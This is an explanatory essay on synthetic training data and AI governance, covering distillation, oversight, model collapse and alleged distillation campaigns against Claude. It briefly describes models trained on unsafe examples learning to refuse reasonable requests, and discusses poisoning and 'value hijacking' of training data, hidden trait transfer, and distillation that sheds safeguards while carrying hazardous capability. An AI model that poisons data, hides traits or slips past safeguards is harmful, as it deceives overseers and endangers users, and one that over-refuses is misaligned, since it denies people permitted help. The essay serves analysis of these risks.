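# Synthetic training data as a governance problem: misuse, unintended bias and shifting values

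## What synthetic training data is and where oversight normally acts

Synthetic training data is training data that a model produced, rather than data people wrote or recorded. It can be text, code, images, or scores that one model gives to another's answers. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now use it at every stage of training, and in at least one large model of 2026 it makes up close to half of the initial training text. Governments and researchers have proposed ways to oversee AI development, several of which rely on assumptions about where data comes from. Thakur and Hausenloy (2025), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Frontier Data Governance With Synthetic Data*, argue that synthetic data undermines those assumptions, and that it can also help malicious actors, introduce unintended biases and let a model's values drift.

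Definitions of synthetic data vary. *Best Practices and Lessons Learned on Synthetic Data* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2024) includes the output of simulations and ordinary algorithms. *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (Kapania, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) covers only the output of generative models, but counts labels and scores as well as text. It also describes "real" and "synthetic" as two ends of a spectrum, since people write the prompts and choose the source material. A web page that a model has reworded falls between the two, so any percentage given for synthetic data depends on how such pages are counted.

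Researchers were already simulating data in the 1970s to make up for missing observations. Generating synthetic data now takes less effort, because a developer who once needed a purpose-built generator can write a prompt instead.

### One example, from prompt to training

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how a developer could create synthetic data to train a model to use a weather service. One model generates a user's request for the weekend weather in Leiden and advice on whether an umbrella is necessary. It also generates a correct answer to check against and a simulated forecast tool that takes a city and a number of days. A second model then plays the assistant. It calls the tool for Leiden and two days, receives a simulated forecast of rain on Saturday and clear skies on Sunday, and advises an umbrella for Saturday. A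 verifier checks that the call has the right form, that it matches the request and that the advice agrees with the forecast. If the assistant had requested one day instead of two, the verifier would discard the whole exchange. The developer trains a new model on the exchanges that pass.

The model that generates the data is called the teacher, and the model that trains on it is called the student. Choosing which examples to keep is called curation. Nobody in this example checked the actual weather. The verifier compares one invented item with another, so it can establish whether the exchange is consistent, but not whether it resembles what real users ask or what real services return.

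Many tasks have no such mechanical check, and for these developers often use a second model as a judge. In June 2026 the chip company NVIDIA released Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open-weight language model, meaning that anyone can download, run and alter its parameters. According to the model card, the public description that accompanies the release, the prompts for its chat examples came from people using LMArena, a public site for comparing chatbots (NVIDIA, 2026). GLM-5, a Chinese open-weight model, generated the conversations, and a judge model that NVIDIA had built on Alibaba's Qwen3 selected the best of four candidates. This produced about 1.3 million conversations. NVIDIA's *Stage 0*, a page of training documentation, describes a filter that uses voting instead. For about 3.5 million multiple-choice questions, one model wrote the question, a second model answered it repeatedly, and the majority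 answer was kept.

Developers also filter data with simpler rules. NVIDIA discards malformed examples and repetitive reasoning. Its internal audits also found that some teacher models occasionally produced answers aligned with particular political entities or nationalistic narratives. The company removed these answers by searching for keywords and text patterns, a method that catches only what its designers thought to list.

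Human checking of synthetic data is limited. Kapania and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners and 10 experts in responsible AI, from 14 US organisations, in mid-2024. Most validation was what participants called "spot-checking" or "eyeballing". One practitioner wanted test prompts about a range of social identities, but every response was about tacos because a single example mentioning Mexican food had been accidentally included in the instructions and had overridden the rest. That error was easy to see, but the interviews don't show how many subtler ones were missed. Several participants said that deadlines made checking a lower priority, though practices may have improved since.

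### Kinds of synthetic data

The largest volumes of synthetic data go into pretraining, the early stage in which a model learns to predict text from trillions of tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). This stage produces the base model. Developers have a teacher model either reword existing pages or write new material. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) compares reworded web pages with textbook-style chapters of about 450 tokens. Rewording can change more than style. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes how the data supplier for Trinity Large, an open-weight model from the US company Arcee AI, turned some web pages into question-and-answer form and gave others a more instructional tone.

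Fine-tuning follows pretraining and trains the model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, typically of questions with answers or instructions with responses. Developers can generate many of these from a few human examples. Liu and colleagues cite Code Alpaca, a set of 20,000 programming instructions that its makers generated with ChatGPT from 21 seed tasks.

Model-written preference judgements are easier to overlook, and an inventory that lists only documents would omit them. Developers commonly train a chatbot on comparisons, in which an evaluator marks one of two answers as better. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, human feedback is replaced by a model's critiques and comparisons, based on a short list of written principles. The chatbot may never train on text written by the model that judges its answers, but that model's preferences determine which behaviour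 training rewards. Several of the practitioners Kapania and colleagues interviewed did not at first think of such judgements as synthetic data, or as data at all.

Finally, a model can supply its own training examples. In a method called STaR, the model attempts problems and is then trained on the reasoning that led to correct answers. In self-distillation, developers give the model extra context, such as a worked solution or a set of principles, and then train it to respond the same way without that context. Neither method needs a stronger teacher model, but both depend on something beyond the model's unaided output, either an answer key or the added context.

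### Distillation and its loss function

Distillation is training one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher, or the teacher's probabilities over outputs. At each position in a text, a language model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software then draws one. Only someone with access to the teacher's internals can use all of those probabilities, while others get just the drawn tokens.

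With the probabilities available, training minimises a loss, a number that measures how far the student is from the teacher. In the form that van Duijn and colleagues give, slightly simplified, it is

$$L = \sum_t D(q_t \,\|\, p_t)$$

where *q* stands for the teacher's probabilities at position *t*, *p* for the student's, and *D* for a measure of the gap between them, usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets are identical. Training averages this sum over many texts and adjusts the student to make it smaller.

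For a sentence that begins "On Saturday, expect", the teacher might give "rain" 70%, "showers" 25% and "snow" 5%, while the student gives 50%, 25% and 25%. The divergence is about 0.16, and it shrinks as the student moves probability from snow to rain. If the developer has only the teacher's text, and that text reads "rain", the loss is the negative logarithm of the student's probability for that word, about 0.69. This is ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's writing. A single example doesn't show that "showers" was a reasonable alternative, so the student can learn this only from many samples. Developers who have the probabilities often flatten both sets of probabilities before comparing them, so that the teacher's less likely options count for more.

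Customers of closed commercial models usually get only text, so anyone with an account can distill from text. Distilling from probabilities normally requires an open-weight model or the developer's own model as the teacher. Small student models sometimes learn more from a modest model's short reasoning than from a leading model's long reasoning, so a stronger teacher is not always better.

Methods also differ in when the teacher is involved. In the simplest arrangement, the teacher generates a fixed dataset before the student trains on it, so the student never practises recovering from its own mistakes. In on-policy distillation, the student repeatedly makes an attempt, the teacher scores it token by token, and the student adjusts. NVIDIA used this method late in the training of Nemotron 3 Ultra, with more than ten specialised teachers.

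### Why developers use it, and how much

Most authors put a shortage of human text first among the reasons for using synthetic training data. Forecasts of when that shortage will arrive have changed considerably. Liu and colleagues, writing in 2024, cited a 2022 projection that fresh text would run out in 2050, while the updated projection in van Duijn and colleagues has a median date of 2028. These projections cover public text and depend on how fast datasets grow, so neither date marks a point at which training must stop.

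Cost is a more immediate motive. One practitioner told Kapania and colleagues that a hired security expert could spend up to 45 minutes writing a single adversarial test conversation, which a model can produce for little more than the price of running it. Another could get expert-level mathematics from a model without recruiting mathematicians. Privacy law is a further motive. One participant said that customer feedback had to be deleted after 30 days and was subject to data requests, while a synthetic version carried neither duty, although participants conceded that the law was unclear. This benefit is awkward for overseers because the duties it removes are a form of oversight.

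Developers also want control over what the data contains, such as more examples in a neglected language, harder problems and fewer insults. The taco episode suggests that they have less control than advertised. Competition is another motive. Because every company starts from the same web pages, companies set their models apart through the data they generate. One practitioner was confident that rivals could not reproduce his data even if he told them the method.

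NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) contains an unusually detailed breakdown of the model's pretraining data. The company pretrained the model on 20 trillion tokens in two phases. The categories it describes as synthetic add up to about 47% of the mixture in the first phase, which covered 15 trillion tokens, and about 43% in the second. The true share is probably higher, because the breakdown also lists a 428-billion-token set of code taken from web pages without describing it as synthetic, although the model card names Microsoft's phi-4 as the generator.

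Other recent models use smaller or larger shares of synthetic data. For Trinity Large, the supplier generated over 8 trillion tokens for a 20-trillion-token mixture, and about 6.5 trillion of the generated tokens were reworded web text. *It's All Training* (2026) presents a fully synthetic pretraining corpus generated from 50,000 Wikipedia articles, though the model it reports on has only 600 million parameters, compared with Nemotron's 550 billion. Thakur and Hausenloy write that a large portion of the training data of leading models is already synthetic, but they give no figure.

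### Four points at which oversight can act

Outsiders can influence or check a model's development through computing power, data, access to models, or tests of the finished product.

Computing power is an attractive point for oversight because large training runs need many specialised chips, which are expensive and hard to hide. Overseers can also use the amount of computation as a rough measure of capability. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists a proposal that providers of computing power verify their customers' identities, much as banks do. Thakur and Hausenloy object that distilled models weaken the link between computation and capability. The student model inherits part of what the teacher model learned, but the computation counted for the student's training run leaves out what was used to train the teacher.

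Access controls determine who may query or download a model, and they include account checks, usage limits and contract terms. They also limit who can produce synthetic data, because anyone who can query a teacher model can collect training data from it. These controls work only while the developer keeps the model's parameters private. Once the parameters are public, as with GLM-5, people can run the model without an account that the developer could close.

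A finished model can be tested without knowing how it was made, but synthetic data makes the results harder to interpret. NVIDIA generated practice questions from the training portions of public benchmarks, leaving out the test portions, and in a trial this raised a model's score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 30.8 to 41.9. Some of that gain may come from better reasoning and some from familiarity with the type of question, and the two cannot be separated using the score alone.

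Synthetic data most directly affects oversight of training data, which involves checking where the material came from, who holds rights in it and what has been removed. The record of these facts is the data's provenance.

### When one company collects, processes and trains

Proposals for data oversight generally describe a chain of separate parties. *Large Language Model Supply Chain* (2024) describes data providers, model developers and infrastructure engineers as distinct groups that must work together. *Blockchain-Enabled Accountability in Data Supply Chain* (2024) proposes a "data bill of materials", an inventory of each dataset and the datasets it depends on, which many parties would maintain together. This separation helps an overseer. When one organisation collects data, another cleans it and a third trains on it, each transfer tends to leave a contract, a licence or a delivered file.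 The overseer can also question several parties, and a supplier can refuse to sell.

Thakur and Hausenloy argue that this approach breaks down when the same people generate the data, process it and train on it. The data then moves between machines inside one company, so no sale takes place and no outside supplier holds a second copy. With on-policy distillation, there may be no finished dataset to inspect, because the examples are generated during training and change as the student changes. An overseer would need the company's logs, or the prompts, teachers and filters that produced the examples.

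The argument describes some developers better than others. Arcee AI and its partner Prime Intellect trained Trinity Large, but a separate firm, DatologyAI, curated all of the pretraining data and generated the synthetic part, so data did pass between companies. NVIDIA is closer to the integrated case because it crawls the web, generates data and trains models itself. But it also relied on teacher models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Microsoft, and bought some datasets from vendors. Most of those teachers were open-weight models, which a developer can download without having to tell their makers how it will use them, so fewer of NVIDIA's dealings with outside suppliers produce paperwork.

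Integration can make record-keeping easier. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, 2025) finds that information degrades as it passes from one company to the next. By contrast, a company that generates its own data can log every prompt, teacher model and rejected output. NVIDIA names the generating model and the source material for most of its synthetic datasets, but it marks a number of entries "undisclosed", including datasets it made itself, and outsiders have no other company to ask about those.

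## Three views on whether synthetic data needs rules of its own

Researchers and policymakers disagree about whether synthetic data calls for new rules, as Mantellassi (2024) reports in *Governance Implications of Synthetic Data in the Context of International Security*. In October 2024 the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research held a seminar on the question for experts from industry, universities and international organisations, mainly with military AI in mind. Some writers think synthetic data opens a gap that existing rules don't cover. Others regard the risks as ordinary problems of data quality, and still others want to use synthetic data to make models safer. Several writers hold more than one of these views.

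### Synthetic data as a gap in governance

Thakur and Hausenloy begin with deliberate harm, where a malicious actor can use a model to mass-produce skewed data that misleads the models trained on it. This is a form of poisoning, which means deliberately placing material in training data to change how the resulting model behaves. Thakur and Hausenloy also describe "value hijacking", where the attacker targets the model's values, and they name healthcare, finance and public policy as the areas where the resulting errors would do most damage. Poisoning is older than language models, but a model can write thousands of varied examples in the time a person needs to write a few.

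Thakur and Hausenloy's other two challenges, value drift and spontaneous bias, can arise without an attacker. A model that trains mostly on synthetic data gets less exposure to real human interaction, including its linguistic subtleties and cultural norms, so the model's values may drift from what society expects. Spontaneous bias arises when developers repeatedly retrain a model on its own output. Small biases can then accumulate, and large networks are too opaque for anyone to predict which ones will. Thakur and Hausenloy expect the same retraining loop to entrench bad values, so evidence about the loop is relevant to both challenges.

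They also argue more broadly that distillation weakens oversight of computing power and that in-house data generation weakens oversight of data. If both points hold, a regulator can't make up for weak oversight of data by watching chips more closely. They discuss distillation only in this part of the argument. The misuse challenge is about poisoned data, although copying a capable model could also help a malicious actor.

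Thakur and Hausenloy presented this short paper at a 2025 workshop of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. It reports no experiments and relies on earlier literature, some of it about much simpler systems. Two of the works it cites on poisoning, from 2012 and 2018, describe attacks on support vector machines and regression models, statistical methods that long predate today's language models. The three challenges are hypotheses, and the evidence for them has to come from later experiments.

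The data oversight they have in mind comes from an earlier paper. Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024), in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, proposed measures for the different companies along the data supply chain. Their five main proposals are:

- canary tokens, which are unique strings that a data producer plants in its text to detect unauthorised training;
- filtering of harmful material;
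- mandatory reporting on datasets;
- better security for datasets and for the programs that generate data;
- identity checks by data vendors on their customers.

Synthetic data would weaken some of these measures more than others. A teacher model that rewords a page will probably drop the canary token, and identity checks do nothing when there is no vendor. Reporting and security duties can cover generated data as easily as purchased data, and filtering works as long as the harmful content is visible in the text. Hausenloy and colleagues also consider synthetic data made covertly, or with a model beyond any regulator's reach. Even a reporting duty would be hard to enforce in those cases.

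*Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) argues that policies singling out the largest and most compute-intensive models rest on an outdated idea of where the risk lies, and that regulators should assess models and datasets in combination. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) adds that even relatively small models can reach equivalent results if their training data is specific enough. It concedes that data is easy to copy and increasingly easy to synthesise, but argues that oversight need not fail, because frontier training still needs computing power that overseers can detect. Detecting a training run does not reveal what data went into it, so the paper recommends combining oversight of computing power with oversight of data. This only partly answers Thakur and Hausenloy, because it suits very large training runs better than the small distilled models that worry them.

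Whitney and Norman (2024) argue in *Real Risks of Fake Data* that synthetic data separates the people whom data describes from the people whom models affect. They illustrate this with American privacy enforcement. The United States had no general federal privacy law when they wrote, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) policed data collection largely through its authority over deceptive business practices. When a company had collected data without proper consent, the FTC could require it, as part of a settlement, to delete both the data and any model trained on it. The FTC did this with the photo service Everalbum and with Kurbo, a WeightWatchers product. Losing a model can hurt a company more than a modest fine, because the model may be its most valuable asset.

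Synthetic data makes this remedy harder to use. If software assembles a face from a few body scans, there may be no identifiable person the developer should have asked for consent. If a model generated the data from real records, investigators must work out which generated examples and later models descend from records the company had no right to use. That takes detailed internal logs, which not every company keeps. Whitney and Norman consider the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which trained a facial recognition system on footage from its own shops without customers' consent. The FTC acted against Rite Aid on the separate ground of unfairness, in a case with unusually bad facts. If the company had trained on synthetic faces, unfairness would have been the only ground available.

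Whitney and Norman also see a shift of power to developers, who often generate data to fill in for people missing from existing datasets. Those people have no say in how they are portrayed. The dataset can look diverse while reflecting its designers' assumptions, a risk Whitney and Norman call "diversity-washing". Their argument about consent has limits, some of which they acknowledge. The FTC's cases ended in settlements, so the extent of its power is still undefined, and data that a model generates from real people's records is still derived from those records. The argument also matters far more for faces and medical records than for synthetic mathematics problems.

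Estimates of the legal gap depend on how it is measured. *The Synthetic Mirror* (2025) searched major AI and privacy laws for phrases such as "synthetic data" and "AI-generated data". It found a mention of synthetic data only in the European Union's AI Act, in an article on data quality for high-risk systems, and describes a "near-total legal vacuum". But the search deliberately left out "AI-generated content" and "synthetic content", which are more common in legal texts, and no word search can find rules that apply to all training data. *The Conscience Fallacy* mentions two such rules. Chinese law allows developers to train only on data they obtained lawfully, and a company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must publish a summary of its training material.

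A rule can also apply to synthetic data but fit it badly. Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated output as such, and *Transparency as Architecture* (2026) argues that this duty conflicts with the technical needs of synthetic-data pipelines. The student model can learn any mark that survives processing as a pattern, and a mark lost in processing no longer identifies the data as AI-generated.

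The United Nations University has come closest to asking for separate treatment. In *The Use of Synthetic Data to Train AI Models*, Marwala, Fournier-Tombs and Stinckwich (2023) urged policymakers to recognise synthetic data as "a critical and unique issue" and to set up a working group on it within global AI governance. The university's *Recommendations on the Use of Synthetic Data to Train AI Models* apply to any system that uses some synthetic data in training. Most large language models now do, so rules that broad would amount to rules for AI training in general.

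### Good practice as a sufficient answer

Other writers hold that synthetic data goes wrong in much the same ways as other data, and that developers know the remedies: keep the real data, verify what the model generates and document the method.

Mantellassi sets out a version of this position for governments. Bias, unreliability and poor traceability also affect real data, and the seminar report treats synthetic data as complicating these problems rather than adding new ones. It therefore advises governments to ask first how established principles such as responsibility and traceability apply, and to adapt them where they fall short. Detailed guidelines may also be premature, because the field has few settled practices and because what counts as good data depends on its purpose. For example, armed forces training a model to identify vehicles want realistic images, while planners rehearsing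 an unprecedented scenario want data that departs from reality.

The report does identify complications for governments. Synthetic data can add another party, the supplier who generated it, which makes it harder to say who is responsible for an error. Thakur and Hausenloy worry about the reverse, a single company doing everything. Both arrangements exist, and a rule designed for one may not cover the other. Mantellassi also raises the possibility of a market in synthetic datasets that malicious actors could use, and suggests studying whether export controls should cover some of these datasets.

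*Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* (2026) questions whether the law should draw its line between collected and synthetic data. It replies to the legal scholars Michal Gal and Orla Lynskey, who had argued that synthetic data would transform how companies use data. It proposes sorting synthetic data by the background knowledge and the assumptions about reality used to make it. For example, a reworded encyclopedia article takes its facts from the original, while an invented conversation about the weather in Leiden depends on a model's assumptions about what people ask. The two need different checks, but a single rule for all synthetic data would treat them alike.

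The most detailed scientific argument for calm concerns model collapse, the loss of variety and accuracy under recursive training, in which each generation of models trains on data from the one before. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of the term. Three define collapse by how much a model's average error on real data rises, which may be by any amount, catastrophically or without limit. Four concern the model's output, which may lose nearly all variety, blur or drop whole categories, omit rare cases, or include things with no basis in the real data. Under the last, collapse means that additional data stops improving the model at the usual rate.

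These differences have caused confusion. In one experiment with an image generator, error doubled over several rounds and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because error had risen, while another group concluded from the same graph that collapse had been avoided because error had stopped rising. A policymaker who reads only the headline finding of each paper would think the two groups disagreed about the facts.

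Schaeffer and colleagues also object that many of the alarming experiments delete all existing data after each round and train the next model only on its predecessor's output. No leading developer works this way. Developers keep their real data, add synthetic data to it, and improve their filters as their datasets grow. Under those conditions, Schaeffer and colleagues do not expect error to rise catastrophically or without limit. They do expect models to lose some rare material, at a rate nobody yet knows, and warn that the harm often falls on minority groups.

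Two later papers refine this picture. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that average error over many training runs is a poor guide, because a developer of a large language model can afford only one run. It defines collapse by what becomes practically certain to happen in a single sequence of models. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) concludes from a mathematical analysis that collapse comes from unstable data sources, not from synthetic data as such, so a model trained only on synthetic data can remain stable if everything upstream of it is stable. This is good news for careful developers, but it makes the origins of their data decisive. A developer can record only its own steps, not those of the company that built its teacher model.

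The reassurance is also limited, because Schaeffer and colleagues write only about pretraining on web data when nobody is trying to cause harm. Even if they are right on every point, Thakur and Hausenloy's concern about poisoning remains, and so does most of their concern about values.

Liu and colleagues apply the same practical outlook more widely, recommending rigorous testing, fairness assessments and mixing synthetic with real data. They acknowledge two obstacles. Synthetic preference judgements may misrepresent what people value, and a model trained on them can then behave in ways people don't want. Synthetic data may also contain reworded versions of test questions, which the usual search for matching text fails to detect, so a good score becomes weaker evidence of a good model. They advise developers to keep private tests of their own, though these are less useful to outsiders, who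 have to take the results on trust.

There is little dispute about the practices themselves. Marwala and colleagues, who call synthetic data a unique issue, recommend diverse sources, published quality measures, disclosure of provenance and a preference for real data where possible. Almost any advocate of quality control could agree with these recommendations. The disagreement is about whether developers will follow them unprompted. The practitioners whom Kapania and colleagues interviewed mostly checked by eye, often under deadline, which suggests that at least some would not.

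### Synthetic data as a safety instrument

Thakur and Hausenloy propose using synthetic data to counter each of the challenges they identify, rather than asking for less of it. They hope these uses will become tools for governing the most advanced models.

They propose countering malicious data with adversarial training, which means training a model on examples designed to make it fail. Developers would first decide which attacks to cover, such as deceptive prompts. They would then train a generator on a seed collection of real examples, use it to produce many attacks, and fine-tune the model on these over several rounds, testing it after each. The authors acknowledge that the result is only as good as the list of attacks, and that a generator with too little variety can introduce biases of its own. They do not discuss the mismatch between this method and the challenge they described, which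 was poisoned training data. Practice against hostile prompts teaches a model to handle bad inputs once it is in use, but poisoned data changes the model before anyone uses it.

Thakur and Hausenloy propose reducing bias through balancing, in which developers generate additional examples where real ones are scarce. If a bank's transaction records come mostly from cities, a model trained on them will be less accurate for rural customers, and adding synthetic rural transactions could correct the imbalance. This requires knowing what rural transactions look like, so Thakur and Hausenloy ask for advice from industry experts, tests against real data and documentation of the assumptions behind the generated records. These safeguards bring them close to the advocates of quality control. Whitney and Norman distrust balancing because equal numbers do not guarantee that a group is represented accurately.

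Value reinforcement is the most ambitious of the three proposals. Developers would work with ethicists, subject experts and other stakeholders to decide what behaviour is desirable, then collect a small body of text that exemplifies it. A model would generate much more text like it. The developers would discard or correct whatever strayed from the guidelines, train on the rest, and repeat. Thakur and Hausenloy think companies have commercial reasons to do this, since a well-behaved model needs less moderation and causes fewer public embarrassments. They concede that people disagree about which values to promote, that too strict a selection could narrow the model's outlook, and that an attacker could slip subtle biases into the curated text. The proposal also doesn't address their fear that models would lose touch with real human interaction, since a curated corpus gives a model its developers'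 idea of good values instead.

All three proposals describe work for developers. The paper gives regulators no specific power or duty, so it leaves open how public authorities could use the proposals to govern synthetic data.

Practice has moved some way in this direction. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026) presents open-source software that uses a written policy to generate prompts designed to elicit violations, each paired with an answer that follows the policy. Developers can use the pairs to train or test a model. The paper explains that a model asked only for "unsafe" examples produces what its own training taught it to regard as unsafe, which may not match the policy. Many of these examples are harmless, and a model trained on them learns to refuse reasonable requests. Many model licences also forbid using the output to train other models, which limits which models developers can use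 to generate the data.

Liu and colleagues expect synthetic data to help people supervise systems too complex for them to check unaided, for instance by simulating ethical dilemmas and social situations to test a model. Whitney and Norman would accept a more democratic version, in which communities generate the data that represents them. This would address their complaint about power but lose much of the speed and low cost that attract companies to synthetic data.

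### The disputed questions of fact

Some of the disagreement is about principle, and no experiment will settle it. Whitney and Norman's objection about consent would stand even if synthetic data made every model fairer. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that a reader could accept their evidence and still prefer to be over-cautious, because an internet full of poor synthetic text would be hard to clean up. Most of the remaining disagreement is about five questions of fact.

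1. Does copying a stronger model's outputs spread dangerous abilities? If a student acquires them cheaply, limits on large training runs and on access to the strongest models lose much of their force. If it acquires mainly the teacher's style, or if the dangerous part takes resources that copying doesn't supply, those limits keep their value.

2. Does planted material travel from one model to the next? It may fade when a poisoned teacher writes fresh data. If it persists, a developer with scrupulously clean data of its own could still import the problem along with somebody else's model.

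3. Can a trait pass from teacher to student through data that has no visible connection with it? Filters and human reviewers look at content, so they would have nothing to find. Developers who use synthetic data to teach good behaviour would face the same trouble, because a teacher could write impeccable examples and pass on something unwanted with them.

4. Do biases and changes in values arise without anyone intending them, under the conditions in which developers actually train? An experiment that throws away all the real data says little about a company that keeps it. The case for value reinforcement depends on the answer as well, since it is partly a remedy for drift.

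5. Can inspection catch any of this? If tests on a finished model reliably reveal a dangerous ability, a planted behaviour or a skew, regulators can largely ignore how the developer made its data. If they do not, overseers need records of where the data came from, and for data that a company generated itself, those records may exist only inside the company.

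## Does copying a stronger model's outputs make misuse easier?

People who see distillation as a route to misuse usually argue in three steps:

1. A student trained on a stronger model's outputs acquires part of that model's ability.
2. The stronger model's safeguards, meaning its refusal training, filters and account checks, need not come with it.
3. If the student's developer publishes the model's parameters, or weights, nobody can recall them, so any dangerous ability the student has stays available.

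Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) contains all three steps and applies them to Chinese companies that Anthropic accuses of copying its Claude models. Misuse becomes easier in practice only if the student model also acquires something dangerous that malicious actors couldn't already get from another model.

### How much ability the outputs carry

A teacher's written reasoning shows a student how to break a problem into steps, which a bare answer does not. Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, tested how much this matters by fine-tuning a small Qwen model on a larger one's responses to 10,000 prompts. The student scored 67.8% on competition mathematics problems after training on full responses, and 31.4% after training on responses without the reasoning. The lower score was below the student's score before any distillation, so part of the gap reflects damage from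 training on bare answers. Removing the reasoning hardly affected programming ability. Jiang suggests this may be because code already contains the logic of its solution.

Anthropic argues that training on a stronger model's outputs in harmless subjects such as mathematics and programming also passes on dangerous abilities, because general reasoning supports work in every field. Its September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, mentions internal research in which distilled models could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the collected exchanges contained little about those subjects, but it gives no figures. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that training on harmless outputs recovered about 40% of a capability gap in one hazardous field. Anthropic researchers contributed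 to both findings, and the company has a commercial interest in discouraging distillation.

### The campaigns Anthropic describes

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The company said it had attributed each campaign with high confidence, using technical records and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. OpenAI and Google reported similar activity that month. Google's case involved 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare.

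Anthropic next accused Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, of extracting Claude's responses. It did so in a letter of 10 June to two US senators about activity between 22 April and 5 June (eWeek, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). Anthropic alleged nearly 29 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts, aimed at software engineering and at tasks where a model plans and acts over many steps (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). By September it had also accused Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), Xiaomi and SenseTime, bringing the total to seven Chinese developers.

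| Company | Period | Exchanges alleged | When Anthropic made the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Not stated | Over 150,000 | February 2026 |
| Moonshot | Not stated | Over 3.4 million | February 2026 |
| MiniMax | Not stated | Over 13 million | February 2026 |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | Nearly 29 million | June 2026 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | September 2026 |
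| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | September 2026 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | September 2026 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | September 2026 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | September 2026 |

The periods differ in length and the two for Alibaba overlap, so the figures can't be added together or ranked directly. The exchanges also served different purposes, so the totals measure how much the companies used Claude, not how many training examples they obtained. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers to guide another model's training, and Zhipu used most of its traffic over one ten-day period to clean up text it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its internal software. In another ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers'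 requests to Claude and showed the customers the replies as if its Kimi model had written them. Anthropic says Moonshot kept at least some of these exchanges for training.

### The US government's advisory

The US National Security Agency, Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and FBI made a broader accusation on 8 September 2026. Their joint cybersecurity advisory names six companies, including StepFun, which Anthropic had not accused. The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy.

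The advisory's account of DeepSeek doesn't fit the release dates of the models it names. It lists twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were available by then, but most of the others were not. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 in February 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May, and xAI released Grok 4 in July. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 followed in August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September.

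The agencies may have meant later versions, since DeepSeek kept updating both models under the same names and released a new R1 in May 2025. That would explain some entries, such as Claude 3.7, but not GPT-5, Opus 4.1 or Sonnet 4.5, which all came out after the period the advisory gives. Most likely, the agencies merged information about several versions and periods. DeepSeek may still have distilled American models, but the list is not evidence that the newer models on it contributed to the R1 that attracted worldwide attention in January 2025.

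The agencies also list gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled, which is odd because OpenAI had released that model's weights for anyone to download.

### How much distillation contributed

Chinese officials and commentators reject the accusations. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, quotes a foreign ministry spokesperson who called the American government's claims groundless. It also quotes Tian Feng, who says that distillation is standard across the industry and that Anthropic wants to hold back Chinese competitors. Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which was among the companies accused three months later.

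Anthropic acknowledges that distillation is standard practice but objects to it when done without permission. American developers also train on data from Chinese models. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the American company Thinking Machines used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its Inkling model. Zhipu's GLM-5 generated chat data for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra. If Zhipu trained GLM-5 on Claude's outputs, some of what GLM-5 learned from them may have returned to the United States through an open-weight model that NVIDIA was free to use.

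The accusers' motives are a fair reason to read their claims carefully. Cheaper imitations could take customers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic also supports controls on chip exports to China. In its February account, it argues that people wrongly treat Chinese progress as proof that those controls fail, when much of that progress comes from American models. This argument is stronger if distillation contributed more. Critics also accuse Anthropic of hypocrisy. In September 2025, it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had downloaded about 500,000 books from pirate libraries (Fortune, 2026). The settlement is relevant to the company's standing to complain, but not to whether its outputs improved other models.

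Several independent commentators think the accusers overstate distillation's importance. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) describes data from leading models as an efficient way to start a model reasoning, but far from the main reason for Chinese progress. The blog Interconnected predicts that losing access to those models would be a temporary setback, harder on independent labs than on large technology companies with their own data. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, adds that open-weight models are now strong enough to be used as teachers, which makes access to Claude or GPT less necessary. These are informed opinions, and none rests on a measurement of how much a particular Chinese model gained from distillation.

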